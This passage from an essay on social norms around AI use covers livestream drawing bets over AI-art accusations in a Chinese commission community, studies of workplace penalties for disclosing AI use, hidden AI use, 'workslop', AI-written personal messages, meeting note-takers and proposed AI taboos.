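Voters are usually artists certified by a commission site, or buyers who can show they have spent enough on art. They study how the artist sketches, chooses colours and handles difficult details. After the vote, the intermediary gives the stakes to the winner and publishes the result. In one case, the accuser posted a survey in which voters first proved they were eligible, then compared the disputed picture with the new one at two stages of completion and judged whether the artist had used generative AI. Of 202 voters, 157 (77.7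 per cent) said yes.

An artist who loses the duidu may face public warnings, be blacklisted and lose commissions. After mass complaints, some have also lost their certification. But the community cannot keep anyone out for good, because a banned artist can open a new account. It also has little power over an artist whose customers have never heard of the duidu.

### Ten wins for accusers and none for artists

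Shen and colleagues list 20 outcomes for the people they interviewed. Accusers won ten of the bets and artists won none. One side or the other cancelled eight, and two were still in progress.

Accused artists sometimes win. *疯魔化的AI对赌事件* (脑极体, 2026) describes an artist called Xiaolin who redrew a disputed picture over six hours, in front of about ten thousand people, for a stake of 4,100 yuan. Voters sided with him by 59 to 21. The commentary gives no source for the story, but an accuser whom Shen and colleagues interviewed estimated that ten or twenty artists had cleared their names.

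The sample cannot show how often voters find against artists. The researchers recruited people who had posted about duidus on Xiaohongshu, and an accuser who has won has more reason to post than an artist who wants to forget the dispute. Eleven of the 17 participants had been accusers and five had been intermediaries, with two having been both. Only three were accused artists. Two of them had lost, and the other's bet had been cancelled. All the participants were young women from one community. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed much of what happens when an artist wins.

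Accusers probably win most of the bets that reach a vote. One participant suggested that this is because people rarely challenge an artist whose work looks normal. The high win rate could mean that accusers choose their targets well, or that voters tend to believe the accuser. To tell which, a researcher would need disputed pictures whose origin is known.

### What a live drawing proves

A duidu gives its clearest result when the artist's live drawing is far worse than the disputed picture. 差评 compares a polished commission with a live drawing in which the joints are badly twisted. Anatomy takes years to learn, so nerves can't easily explain a gap that large. One accuser thought ten minutes of sketching could settle an obvious case.

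Drawing well on a stream doesn't prove that an artist made an earlier commission without AI, because a skilled artist may still have generated it to save time. One of the intermediaries described a well-known artist who clearly had the skill to make the disputed picture, though many people still believed that AI had retouched it. Artists can also cheat during the stream by looking at a reference off camera, using software to trace a hidden image, or having someone else draw. In one case, the person negotiating through the artist's account turned out to be speaking for a different artist.

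A poor performance can also mislead voters. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, while viewers mocked her, and was only partly satisfied with the result. In another case, the artist had to keep toilet breaks to five minutes. Some artists avoid correcting lines for fear of looking suspicious. Voters are meant to allow for such conditions, but they can't know how much worse a particular artist draws under them.

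Details that seem to prove AI use can have another explanation. One accuser said an artist had reproduced a strange error from the disputed picture. She took this to mean that the artist had learned the picture by copying an AI image. But an artist who always draws ears badly would also repeat that mistake without copying an AI image.

The best-known case shows how hard it is for an artist to settle an accusation of AI use by drawing. Qian writes in *Prove You're Human* that in October 2025 Xiaohongshu flagged a commissioned picture by an artist known as Shuixing as possibly containing AI. Chinese rules have required platforms to flag such images since September 2025. Shuixing completed a full illustration live, but the person accusing Shuixing remained unconvinced, and Qian writes that the dispute faded without being resolved. 差评 reports instead that most onlookers believed Shuixing until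 a prominent artist concluded that the disputed picture was traced from an AI image.

Duidu voters watch the same stream after reading the same accusation, so many will make the same mistake. A large vote therefore protects less against individual mistakes than it would if voters judged independently. In that case, if each of 202 voters had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Accusers and intermediaries have sometimes removed hints from the chat, and one accuser described muting viewers who disagreed. Several participants also said that a famous artist's opinion could settle a case when the vote did not.

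The community treats refusing to draw as a sign of guilt. This is poor reasoning, because a refusal would be good evidence only if innocent artists rarely refused. One accuser pointed out that many artists are socially anxious, and the artist who drew after work had refused to show her hands and surroundings because she found the demand degrading. And artists who did use AI have good reason to agree to draw, since, as 差评 notes, refusing would condemn them anyway. Accusers face similar but milder pressure to bet, because people may treat an accusation without a bet as slander.

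### Rules that change and reputations that don't recover

Some duidus have no written agreement, and participants described rules changing the day before a stream, during it or after the result. One accused artist thought she only had to finish the drawing and show that it was handmade, and learned after losing that other conditions applied. Newcomers are especially disadvantaged because they may not know what the community regards as suspicious and have to negotiate with people who do.

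The intermediary is another weak point. Participants described intermediaries who took bribes or a share of the stakes, and one who ran off with the money. When an accuser looked into having the agreement notarised and shared the costs, the artist withdrew. Other participants suggested holding the stakes with an established trading platform, which would protect the money but not make the verdict more accurate.

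The worst losses have little to do with the money staked. One accused artist, whose duidu never reached a verdict, reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case for insult. One accuser worried about what public accusations might do to the many children in the community. An intermediary quoted by 脑极体 said that whichever side loses is abused. Shen and colleagues found few ways to restore the reputation of an artist who turns out to be innocent, and the stake is small compensation for lost customers.

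Suspicion affects artists who never face a duidu. Some now keep sketches and recordings in case they are accused, and Shen and colleagues think fear of accusation may discourage artists from trying a new style. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) collected dozens of comments accusing him of using AI or wondering whether he had, although he draws by hand and publishes timelapse videos. He believes AI companies trained their systems on more than 20 years of his work without permission, which would help explain why AI images resemble his.

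A long public record can help an artist accused of using AI. In December 2026 the Chinese illustrator Li Chen posted a picture and asked what to do now that people suspected even him. *知名画家被质疑用AI创作后发帖求助* (百姓关注, 2026) reports that many commenters defended him, and some recognised his style from their school textbooks, for which he had drawn 128 illustrations. An 18-year-old who has just started selling commissions has no audience that already knows their style.

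Most participants still thought duidus worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent. One called the livestream "a filter", and another said that public scrutiny made it riskier to use AI quietly. This is plausible for people who cannot draw, but less persuasive for skilled artists who use AI to save time, since they have the best chance of passing. Honest artists also have to live with the threat of an accusation.

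### What counts as using AI?

Community members agreed that it was wrong to sell a generated picture as hand-drawn. They disagreed about whether artists could use AI for ideas, pose references or images to trace, or use brushes that automate part of the drawing. Many judged such methods by whether the artist's own skill and decisions remained central.

The vote leaves little room for these differences. Suppose two voters both believe that an artist copied a pose from an AI image and drew everything else unaided. One may answer that the artist used generative AI and the other that the artist did not. They disagree about the rule, not about what happened, but a count of their answers would hide this. Shen and colleagues argue that the community works out the meaning of AI use through these disputes, but a yes-or-no verdict gives the next artist little guidance. The two sides could avoid some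 of this confusion by agreeing before the vote which methods the artist is accused of using.

Disclosure matters because buyers mainly complain about deception. An artist who tells a buyer that the pose came from an AI reference has not misrepresented the work, and the buyer can ask for a lower price or go elsewhere. But this community expects artists to oppose AI publicly, so an artist who discloses using it may lose other customers. When people condemn AI use whether or not it is disclosed, the rule has become a taboo. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes a similar problem in American entertainment, where people may treat someone who used a chatbot to think through an idea like someone who generated the whole work, and neither admitting nor denying AI use offers much protection.

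Drawing a picture by hand does not settle the question either. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes buyers who pay artists to remake AI-generated pictures. The artist does the drawing, deceives nobody, and could repeat it on a livestream. Someone who objects only to deception should have no complaint, but someone who also wants the idea to be human might still vote against the artist.

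## What co-workers think of people who use AI

Office workers may think less of a colleague who uses an LLM but say nothing, so the colleague can't respond as an illustrator accused of using AI can. The colleague has usually broken no rule, and their employer may even be paying for the LLM. But a poor opinion is still a sanction, because the colleague may get less help, be trusted less or miss a promotion.

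Co-workers' disapproval of AI use is an informal sanction, so no one has decided what it is for. It may discourage people from passing on output they have not read if co-workers think less of those who do. But if co-workers think less of anyone who admits to using AI, careful users suffer too, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop admitting it.

### Lost trust and presumed laziness

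Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments, published in 2025, in which more than 5,000 people judged individuals or firms that had used AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

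According to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that disclosing AI use makes a person's work seem less legitimate. People have an idea of how a professor or designer ought to do the job, and using AI doesn't fit it. In Bicchieri's terms, the person has violated a normative expectation.

The findings give people a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Schilke and Reimann warn in a summary for the University of Arizona that people lose even more trust if somebody else exposes them. But suppose that disclosure lowers trust by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30. People who hide their use then lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three, and an LLM's help with a report often leaves no trace.

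Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied the workplace more directly in four experiments with 4,439 people. Dolan (2025) describes them in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to consider them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to mention the tool. In another, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from another source or from no one. These participants did rate the AI users as lazier and less competent, regardless of the employee's age, gender or job.

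Financial incentives did not remove prejudice about AI use. When 1,718 people played hiring managers whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed, those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it every day.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) suggest in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* that observers presume laziness because AI lets people get results with less effort and ability. In their view, this makes it unclear what a good result shows about the worker, and observers assume the worst.

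Presumed laziness and lost legitimacy are hard to tell apart as explanations for these results. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital tasks, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better suited. That fits both explanations, because using AI for a job it obviously suits is neither lazy nor improper. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* likewise reports far less criticism of using AI for code or schedules than for personal messages.

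Reif told Dolan that the main limitation was that the evaluators did not know the people they judged. Someone who has watched a colleague work hard for ten years may not think less of them for using an LLM. *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* (Zhang, Geng and Qi, 2026) surveyed 406 Chinese students about a real classmate. Students who thought the classmate used AI heavily trusted them somewhat less (a correlation of −0.19), but perceived AI use had no significant direct association with trust when the classmate seemed to understand AI well. The survey can't show whether the distrust came first, since students may assume that classmates they distrust let AI do their work.

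### Paying to punish

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up money to act on their disapproval of LLM users, rather than just report it in a questionnaire at no cost.

The researchers first paid 143 people in Britain to count how often a particular emoji appeared in each of five crowded grids, with a 20p bonus for each correct count. Nearly all of these workers could press a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always right. The researchers then gave 40p each to 491 other people, chosen to represent the British public. These people could keep the money or spend some of it to destroy the bonuses of workers who had got all five grids right. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, so destroying a full £1 bonus cost 20p, and they gained nothing by doing so. Each person decided what to do about workers at every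 level of LLM use, and the researchers carried out one of the decisions at random.

The table shows the average share of the bonus that people destroyed. They knew how many grids some workers had actually solved with the LLM, but for others they knew only the number the worker had reported.

| Grids solved with the LLM | Observed use | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
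| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, workers who had used the LLM for every grid lost 36 per cent of their bonuses. Some people will destroy a stranger's money for no apparent reason, and workers who had never had access to the LLM still lost 9.8 per cent, so using it for every grid accounts for about 26 of the 36 percentage points. Responses varied widely, and half the participants destroyed a fifth or less of the heaviest users' bonuses. The workers had broken no rule by using the LLM, because the researchers had offered it to them.

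Workers who reported no use lost slightly more than workers whom the software had recorded as not using the LLM. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this to suspicion that people who deny using AI are lying, and conclude that neither honesty nor unaided work protects anyone. But denial seems to protect people rather well despite this suspicion, since workers who used the LLM for all five grids and admitted it lost 32p on average, whereas those who reported no use lost less than 12p.

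Counting emojis is an unusual job because the count is useless, so there is only the worker's effort to reward. People were also asked to judge every level of AI use in turn, which may have encouraged them to raise the punishment at each step. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two games, also with real money, in which people could punish partners who disclosed that AI had helped them write a message, but mostly didn't.

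### Worse work for the sake of appearances

Fear of disapproval can also stop people from using AI when it would help. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice, they saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, and they could change their answer to match. A personnel specialist then scored them, and a high score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay.

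Workers who knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases and got 79.1 per cent of the images right. Those who knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched did so in only 26.2 per cent of cases and got 76.4 per cent right. Assuring the specialist that all the workers had good records, and telling the workers that this had been done, made no difference.

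The workers all knew that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI, so following good advice was what the employer wanted. But they were right to worry. When Almog had some of them score one another, with their own pay depending partly on their partner's accuracy, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. Disapproval here reduced AI use that improved the work.

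### Code review at Microsoft

This penalty matters especially to programmers, because many projects now expect them to disclose AI use. In an experiment at a large Chinese technology company, reported by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) in *Research*, engineers rated the author of identical code 9 per cent less competent when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

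In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) looked for the same penalty among 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8 per cent of whom used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed four code changes, each supposedly by a different colleague. Each description ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." The page also gave the author's rank, either the lowest or a senior one called principal engineer. The researchers varied these details at random, so the same code appeared under different labels.

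Butler and colleagues detected no penalty for AI. On a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation, the sentence about AI changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.034. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.130 to +0.061. They convert the penalty at the Chinese company to about −0.28 on this scale, far outside that range. Their result therefore rules out a penalty that large for engineers like these and a disclosure like this one, but not a penalty a little under half that size.

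The reviewers may also have overlooked the sentence, and nobody asked them afterwards whether they had seen it. At least some had noticed, because their optional comments mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of code labelled as AI-assisted, compared with 7 of 236 reviews of the other code. If only four in ten noticed it, the effect on those people could be two and a half times the average effect, and the range would stretch to about −0.33, which would include the Chinese result.

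The same engineers rated principal engineers 0.178 units more competent than beginners for identical code, so labels could sway them. But the author's rank stayed at the top of the page, next to a photograph, while the disclosure was one sentence in a description. The length of a disclosure can matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that news readers' trust fell when a disclosure described the use of AI in detail, but not when it took a single line, although about two-thirds of the readers said they preferred the detail.

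### Familiarity or responsibility

Butler and colleagues suggest they found no penalty because AI use had become normal among the reviewers. They also note that their sentence named a person as the author and AI as that person's tool, so a person was still responsible for the code. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, software engineers rejected code more often when it was labeled as a machine's work, but that machine had supposedly worked alone.

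A fair amount of evidence suggests that people familiar with AI judge its users less harshly. At the Chinese company, almost the whole penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI (−0.46 standard deviations, against −0.02 from those who had). Frequent users were kinder in the experiments by Reif and colleagues, and in the emoji experiment regular LLM users raised their punishments less steeply as others' use increased. However, people who like AI are more likely both to use it and to forgive others for using it, so comparing users with non-users can't show that non-users would become more tolerant if they started using it.

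Using AI themselves is evidently not enough to stop people from judging others who use it. Reimann says trust fell even among people who used AI frequently. The freelancers who marked one another down for following the AI had just done the same job with the same AI. The 69 readers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment had all used LLMs. They could not reliably tell who had written a scientific abstract, but their beliefs about who had written it affected their ratings, and they tended to favour human authors.

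Whether AI use is normal in the group may matter more. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) varied this norm directly instead of comparing people who already differed. Participants imagined that they were new at a consulting firm and had asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help with a report, which the client then disliked. They regretted choosing AI more than choosing the analyst, but the difference was smaller if they had seen their boss or colleagues use AI. However, the study measured participants' own regret, not contempt from colleagues.

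Responsibility explains the conflicting results less well. The reviewers at the Chinese company were also judging a human engineer who had used AI, and they still penalized the engineer. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when the AI had only proofread the work. They also argue that people trust someone who discloses AI use less than an AI that does the whole task alone. If people mainly wanted somebody to answer for the work, we would expect them to trust the person more.

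People's views on disclosing AI use depend partly on whether the writer or the AI was in charge. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people descriptions of how someone had written a text. Participants considered disclosure more necessary when much of the AI's output had gone straight into the final version. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers considered disclosure more necessary but writers considered it less so. Writers may therefore feel the least need to disclose the AI use that readers most want to know about. The writer's effort had no significant effect, which counts slightly against the theory that people mainly object to laziness.

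To separate familiarity from responsibility, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment. A company could give an AI coding tool to randomly chosen teams and wait until most people in them used it every day. Engineers from all the teams would then review identical code with one of three notes:

- the author wrote the code without AI;
- the author generated it with AI, checked every line and will fix any faults;
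- the author's AI agent wrote and submitted it, and the author has not read it.

If familiarity removes the penalty, teams with the tool should be more lenient towards both kinds of AI-written code. If responsibility removes it, only the code that the author had checked should escape the penalty, whichever team reviews it. Both could be true, and then checked code would do best in the teams used to AI. The researchers should also ask reviewers at the end whether they had noticed the note.

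If disapproval of co-workers who use AI fades with familiarity alone, it will eventually fade for careless users too, and careful users will have suffered from it in the meantime. Disapproval can do some good if people keep directing it at colleagues who don't read what they send, because those colleagues will still have a reason to change.

### Hidden use and mistaken beliefs

Many workers avoid the penalty by hiding their use of AI. Fortune (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American workers by the software company WalkMe, in which 48.8 per cent said they had hidden their AI use to avoid judgement. Among top executives, the figure was 53.4 per cent. HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* describes a British poll of more than 1,500 people, in which a third did not tell senior colleagues that they used AI and only 13 per cent discussed it openly with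 them. Some may have said nothing because their boss never asked, but about a quarter thought that colleagues would question their ability if they admitted to it.

Even a formal ban often fails to stop people from using AI. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by PagerDuty, another software company, in which 66 per cent of office professionals had done work with AI tools that they thought their employer did not permit. Disapproval alone is unlikely to work better, at least on people who can use AI unobserved. We can learn less from these surveys about people who avoid AI altogether because they fear what others would think.

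Fear of looking incompetent seems to be a major reason people hide their AI use. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* found that this fear, along with anxiety about disclosure, best predicted whether consultants concealed their use. Confusion about the rules also contributes. Sarah Newman of Harvard, who invites passers-by to make anonymous confessions about AI, told Boles (2026), in *Do you have a guilty AI secret?*, that "people don't know what the rules are". One person confessed to using AI to write official policy language "without necessarily disclosing" it.

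Workers may also hide AI use out of pride. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, data science and the creative industries for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*. Some saw removing every sign of AI from a document as proof of their expertise. This is not unreasonable, because noticing what is wrong with an LLM's draft takes knowledge of the subject. But when workers hide their AI use, colleagues can't learn their techniques.

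Secrecy may weaken other ties between colleagues. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using LLMs for work made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, but not when colleagues could see them using the LLM in a shared workspace. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that people may also become less willing to help a colleague who relies on AI, because they attribute the reliance to the colleague's character. The ranchers of Shasta County also kept track of who deserved a favour, but they could see the stray cattle, whereas co-workers may not see a colleague's AI use.

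Because so many people hide their AI use, people in many workplaces misjudge the descriptive norm, which is how common AI use actually is. Xia and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey analysis that found top executives significantly underestimated how much their employees used AI. When executives hide their own use, it is just as hard for employees to know how much executives use AI.

The people who expected harsh judgement in Reif and colleagues' first experiment were right, at least about strangers. But the harshest judges tend to be people who don't use AI. In an office where most people use it secretly, the few who don't can criticise it freely, and everyone else may think most people share their view. People could then keep believing that their co-workers disapprove after most have stopped, much as the Oregon landlords believed that others objected to unmarried couples.

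An employer could correct such a mistake by surveying staff anonymously and publishing the totals, as Debian did with its secret ballot. Managers could also talk about their own use of AI. At Microsoft, where nearly everyone uses AI, engineers rated their comfort with disclosing that they use it to write code at 6.17 out of 7, though the researchers who asked them also worked for Microsoft.

People could also disclose their AI use less bluntly. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues' *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) surveyed a small group of mostly heavy AI users. Those who were wary of disclosure generally preferred describing what they had done to accepting a plain AI label. They feared a label would make others think they had contributed nothing. Whether they would disclose depended more on the people around them than on how proud they were of the work.

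Open enthusiasm for AI can also silence people. A lecturer in the same survey preferred not to mention a failed attempt to use AI at work, because the other staff were "in love with AI".

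## Manners: AI text in messages between people

Many of the people whom co-workers rated lower for using AI had used it in ways that affected no one else. But sending someone AI text, or bringing an AI system into a conversation with them, does affect them, and they may have good reason to object even where no rule forbids it. What they object to depends on whether they asked for advice, expected an apology or came to a meeting.

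### Advice that nobody has read

In *A case for AI taboos*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider tells of a young software developer who asked a senior colleague for feedback and got back text pasted from a chatbot. The colleague was open about the source, but the developer had already asked a chatbot and now wanted a person's judgement.

In *If You are Asking for Human Attention, Demonstrate Human Effort*, the engineer Tom Bedor (2026) describes a teammate who sent him an AI's critique of his design and warned him that they hadn't read it. Bedor wondered why he should read something the teammate had not thought worth reading. He now sends colleagues AI text only if he labels it and adds his own comments.

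Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft staff what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work they receive. Of about 990 people who answered, 63.6 per cent wrote that the sender should read and check the work first, and 18.9 per cent complained that senders saved themselves effort by shifting it to the reader. Only 11.9 per cent asked senders to say whether and how much they had used AI. One person compared getting an AI's answer to their question with getting a "let me google that for you" link, an old insult.

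Respondents wrote these answers in their own words, so the percentages count people who thought to mention a point. The other 36 per cent may also dislike unread text. But all the respondents worked for one technology company, where using AI is routine.

An LLM can make an exchange very lopsided, as in the extractive contributions that LLVM complains about. In *So You Want to Send Me AI-Generated Work*, the journalist Yael Grauer (2026) describes getting story tips with dozens of pages of AI-written analysis. If nine out of ten conclusions are doubtful, Grauer has spent most of the time on errors and no longer trusts the tenth. A single conclusion that the sender had checked would have been more useful.

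### Workslop

Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, coined the word "workslop" in September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes it as AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, list mass production for a wide audience among the typical features of AI slop. Workslop, however, may have only one reader, who can't skip it because reading it is part of their job.

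BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 per cent of 1,150 full-time American desk workers surveyed online had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to people who receive workslop. The annual cost would be $22.3 million if all 10,000 employees lost $186 a month, but $8.9 million if 40 per cent did. The average loss per employee is therefore about $74 a month.

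Even that is a rough estimate, because it relies on respondents' memory of how they spent their time and, as ACS's *Beware the rise of AI generated workslop* points out, on the salaries they reported. Respondents also had to decide which documents were workslop, although people often can't tell whether AI wrote a text. The published figures don't show how much time the same workers lost to colleagues' bad work before LLMs, or how much time the senders saved. BetterUp also has an interest in the problem, because the page that reports the costs advertises its platform as a remedy.

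Senders' own accounts are better evidence, because people have little reason to falsely admit to sending bad work. In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), 53 per cent of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

Niederhoffer and colleagues blame managers more than senders. In their survey, 41 per cent of workers said that leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and those who sent workslop mostly said they were stretched too thin. They also say that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%". But a survey taken at one time can't show that trust was the cause, since people may trust their teammates because nobody sends them workslop. One of the researchers, Robichaux, is chief executive of BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching and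 so benefits if workslop is a failure of leadership.

### Apologies and love letters

An AI-written love letter can hurt even when it is short and pleasant to read, because it misleads the reader about how much thought the sender gave them. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her husband had used ChatGPT to write his wedding vows.

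Scott Claessens and colleagues ran six studies with 3,935 British participants on how people see others who hand tasks to AI. Participants judged people most harshly for using AI on personal messages, even when the sender had finished the message themselves, had good reasons and was honest about it. Claessens told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), that people want effort from their friends and partners because it shows they are invested in the relationship. He noted that people already use pre-written birthday cards. But a printed verse doesn't mislead anyone about who wrote it, because everyone knows it came from a shop.

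*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested how a label stating that AI helped write parts of a message changes people's impression of the sender. The label made the sender of an apology seem less warm, but it made the sender of a message blaming someone seem less cold. People seem to treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, good or bad. If they simply disliked AI users, the label should have made both senders look worse.

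Senders can avoid all this by not saying they used AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex, such as a friend's thank-you letter or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails, and the researchers had lightly edited them. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and diligence. The table shows the average ratings on a standardised scale.

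| What participants learned | Rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI may have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word. Even a reminder that AI might have written the email changed the ratings only modestly. If participants gave AI authorship a probability *p*, and used it to average the ratings for certain human and certain AI authorship, then 0.39(1 − *p*) − 0.94*p* = 0.13, so *p* is about 0.2.

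Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46 per cent of the participants had themselves used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. But that figure includes people who had used it once, or only for editing. A one-in-five chance that AI wrote a whole email may have been about right, or even too high, in November 2024. It is more informative that people who heard nothing about AI were not suspicious, because most messages arrive without any mention of AI.

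Some people don't mind AI text in messages. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no evidence that an AI label made text messages leave a worse impression on a group of mostly science and engineering students.

Recipients rarely suspect that AI was used, so manners depend heavily on the sender's conscience. The consumer researcher Danielle Hass told the Associated Press that people in her experiments felt guilty about using AI for personal messages whether or not they had used AI before. Sarah Newman of Harvard, who worked with the artist Olivia Tai on a project that collects anonymous confessions about AI, suggests imagining that AI wrote your wedding vows. She advises against using it if you wouldn't be comfortable telling your partner.

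### The uninvited note-taker

An AI note-taker records a meeting, transcribes it and sends round a summary. Everyone may find the summary useful but still object that nobody asked before recording them. Kolmogorov Law commissioned a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, reported by WorkClaw, a software vendor. A third said a note-taker had been present in their work meetings, and another 22 per cent didn't know whether one had recorded them. Of the 167 who reported a note-taker, only 35 per cent said someone always asked permission first.

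Jamaica Gleaner's *AI note-takers promise easy meeting recaps, but becomes data someone else holds* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains why people might refuse to have an AI note-taker in a meeting. The company behind it may keep the transcript or train its models on it, and outsiders can search a transcript much more easily than a video. Some note-takers also create voiceprints, which fraudsters could use to get into a bank account. Illinois requires written notice and consent before collecting a voiceprint, so using one of these note-takers there without both can be illegal as well as rude.

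AI note-takers can also affect what people say in meetings and whether they attend. A lawyer told the Associated Press that he says nothing substantive until the note-taker is off. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which note-takers lead fewer people to attend, so fewer people can challenge the AI's account of what happened.

The story suggests several polite ways to refuse, such as offering to take notes by hand and share them. Amy Dufrane, who runs a training company for human resources staff, recommends saying that company policy forbids recording, so that a salesperson doesn't have to be the "bad guy". Her advice shows how awkward refusing can be, especially for a junior employee or someone with something to sell. Xavier University's *Meeting Etiquette for AI Recording and Notetaking Tools* recommends that the person who brings the note-taker ask first, which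 is fairer.

### Five taboos

Schneider thinks people can't rely on their own judgement to use AI well. Most of us know someone who uses AI constantly, can list the dangers and is sure they avoid them, though everyone else can see that they don't. He argues that cultures protect people from such self-deception by forbidding more than the harm itself. His main example is idolatry. Some religious traditions prohibit statues, whether or not anyone worships them, because they don't trust people to know when admiration has become worship.

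He offers five taboos for AI, though he is not sure he would ultimately endorse them. Like any taboo, each also covers harmless cases. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Taboo | What Schneider wants to prevent | A harmless act it would also forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share raw output | Insulting someone who wanted your judgement | Sending a chatbot's exact words to someone studying its mistakes |
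| Don't ask for attention you aren't willing to give | Short thoughts that a bot has padded into long documents | Asking an expert a quick question that takes an hour to answer |
| Don't give bots humanlike names | Attachments to bots that replace human relationships | Naming an AI character in a game |
| Don't promote a project until another person has joined it | Requests for meetings from founders whom only a bot has encouraged | Promoting a good program that one person wrote without AI |
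| Don't require others to automate their work | Employers who replace people instead of developing their skills | Setting an AI exercise in a course about AI |

The first taboo has the most to do with manners, but people sometimes need what it forbids. If a company's chatbot promises a customer a refund that doesn't exist, the engineer who has to fix the chatbot will ask a colleague for its exact reply, and a summary would be useless. ICLR likewise requires reviewers who used an LLM for writing to hand over their exchanges with it, because the organisers want to see what the LLM contributed.

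Schneider could reply that everybody believes their own case is the exception. This is a good reason to distrust a sender who thinks a colleague will enjoy ten pages of chatbot output. It doesn't apply when the recipient has asked for the output, because the sender isn't the one deciding whether it is welcome. A taboo on sending raw output to people who haven't asked for it would keep most of the protection and block few useful messages.

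There is some evidence for Grauer's view that people often vouch for AI output they have not reviewed as thoroughly as they think. But not all the workers who admitted to sending poor AI-generated work were deceiving themselves, and many blamed their workload. A taboo might embarrass them into stopping, though it wouldn't give them more time.

Schneider accepts that taboos need sanctions that "exact a cost", and hopes these can be compassionate. He also concedes that people have enforced taboos with great cruelty and sometimes forgotten what they were for.

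### Etiquette as a conversation

Bianca Wylie also wants a cultural response, but not fixed prohibitions. In *It’s Not Illegal, But It’s Rude* (In the Meantime), she argues that much of the trouble with AI at work falls outside law and compliance rules. People disagree about what is acceptable, don't know how to bring it up, and say nothing. The software companies that encourage rude uses of AI don't have to deal with the friction they cause, and she objects to letting a handful of these companies set everyone's norms.

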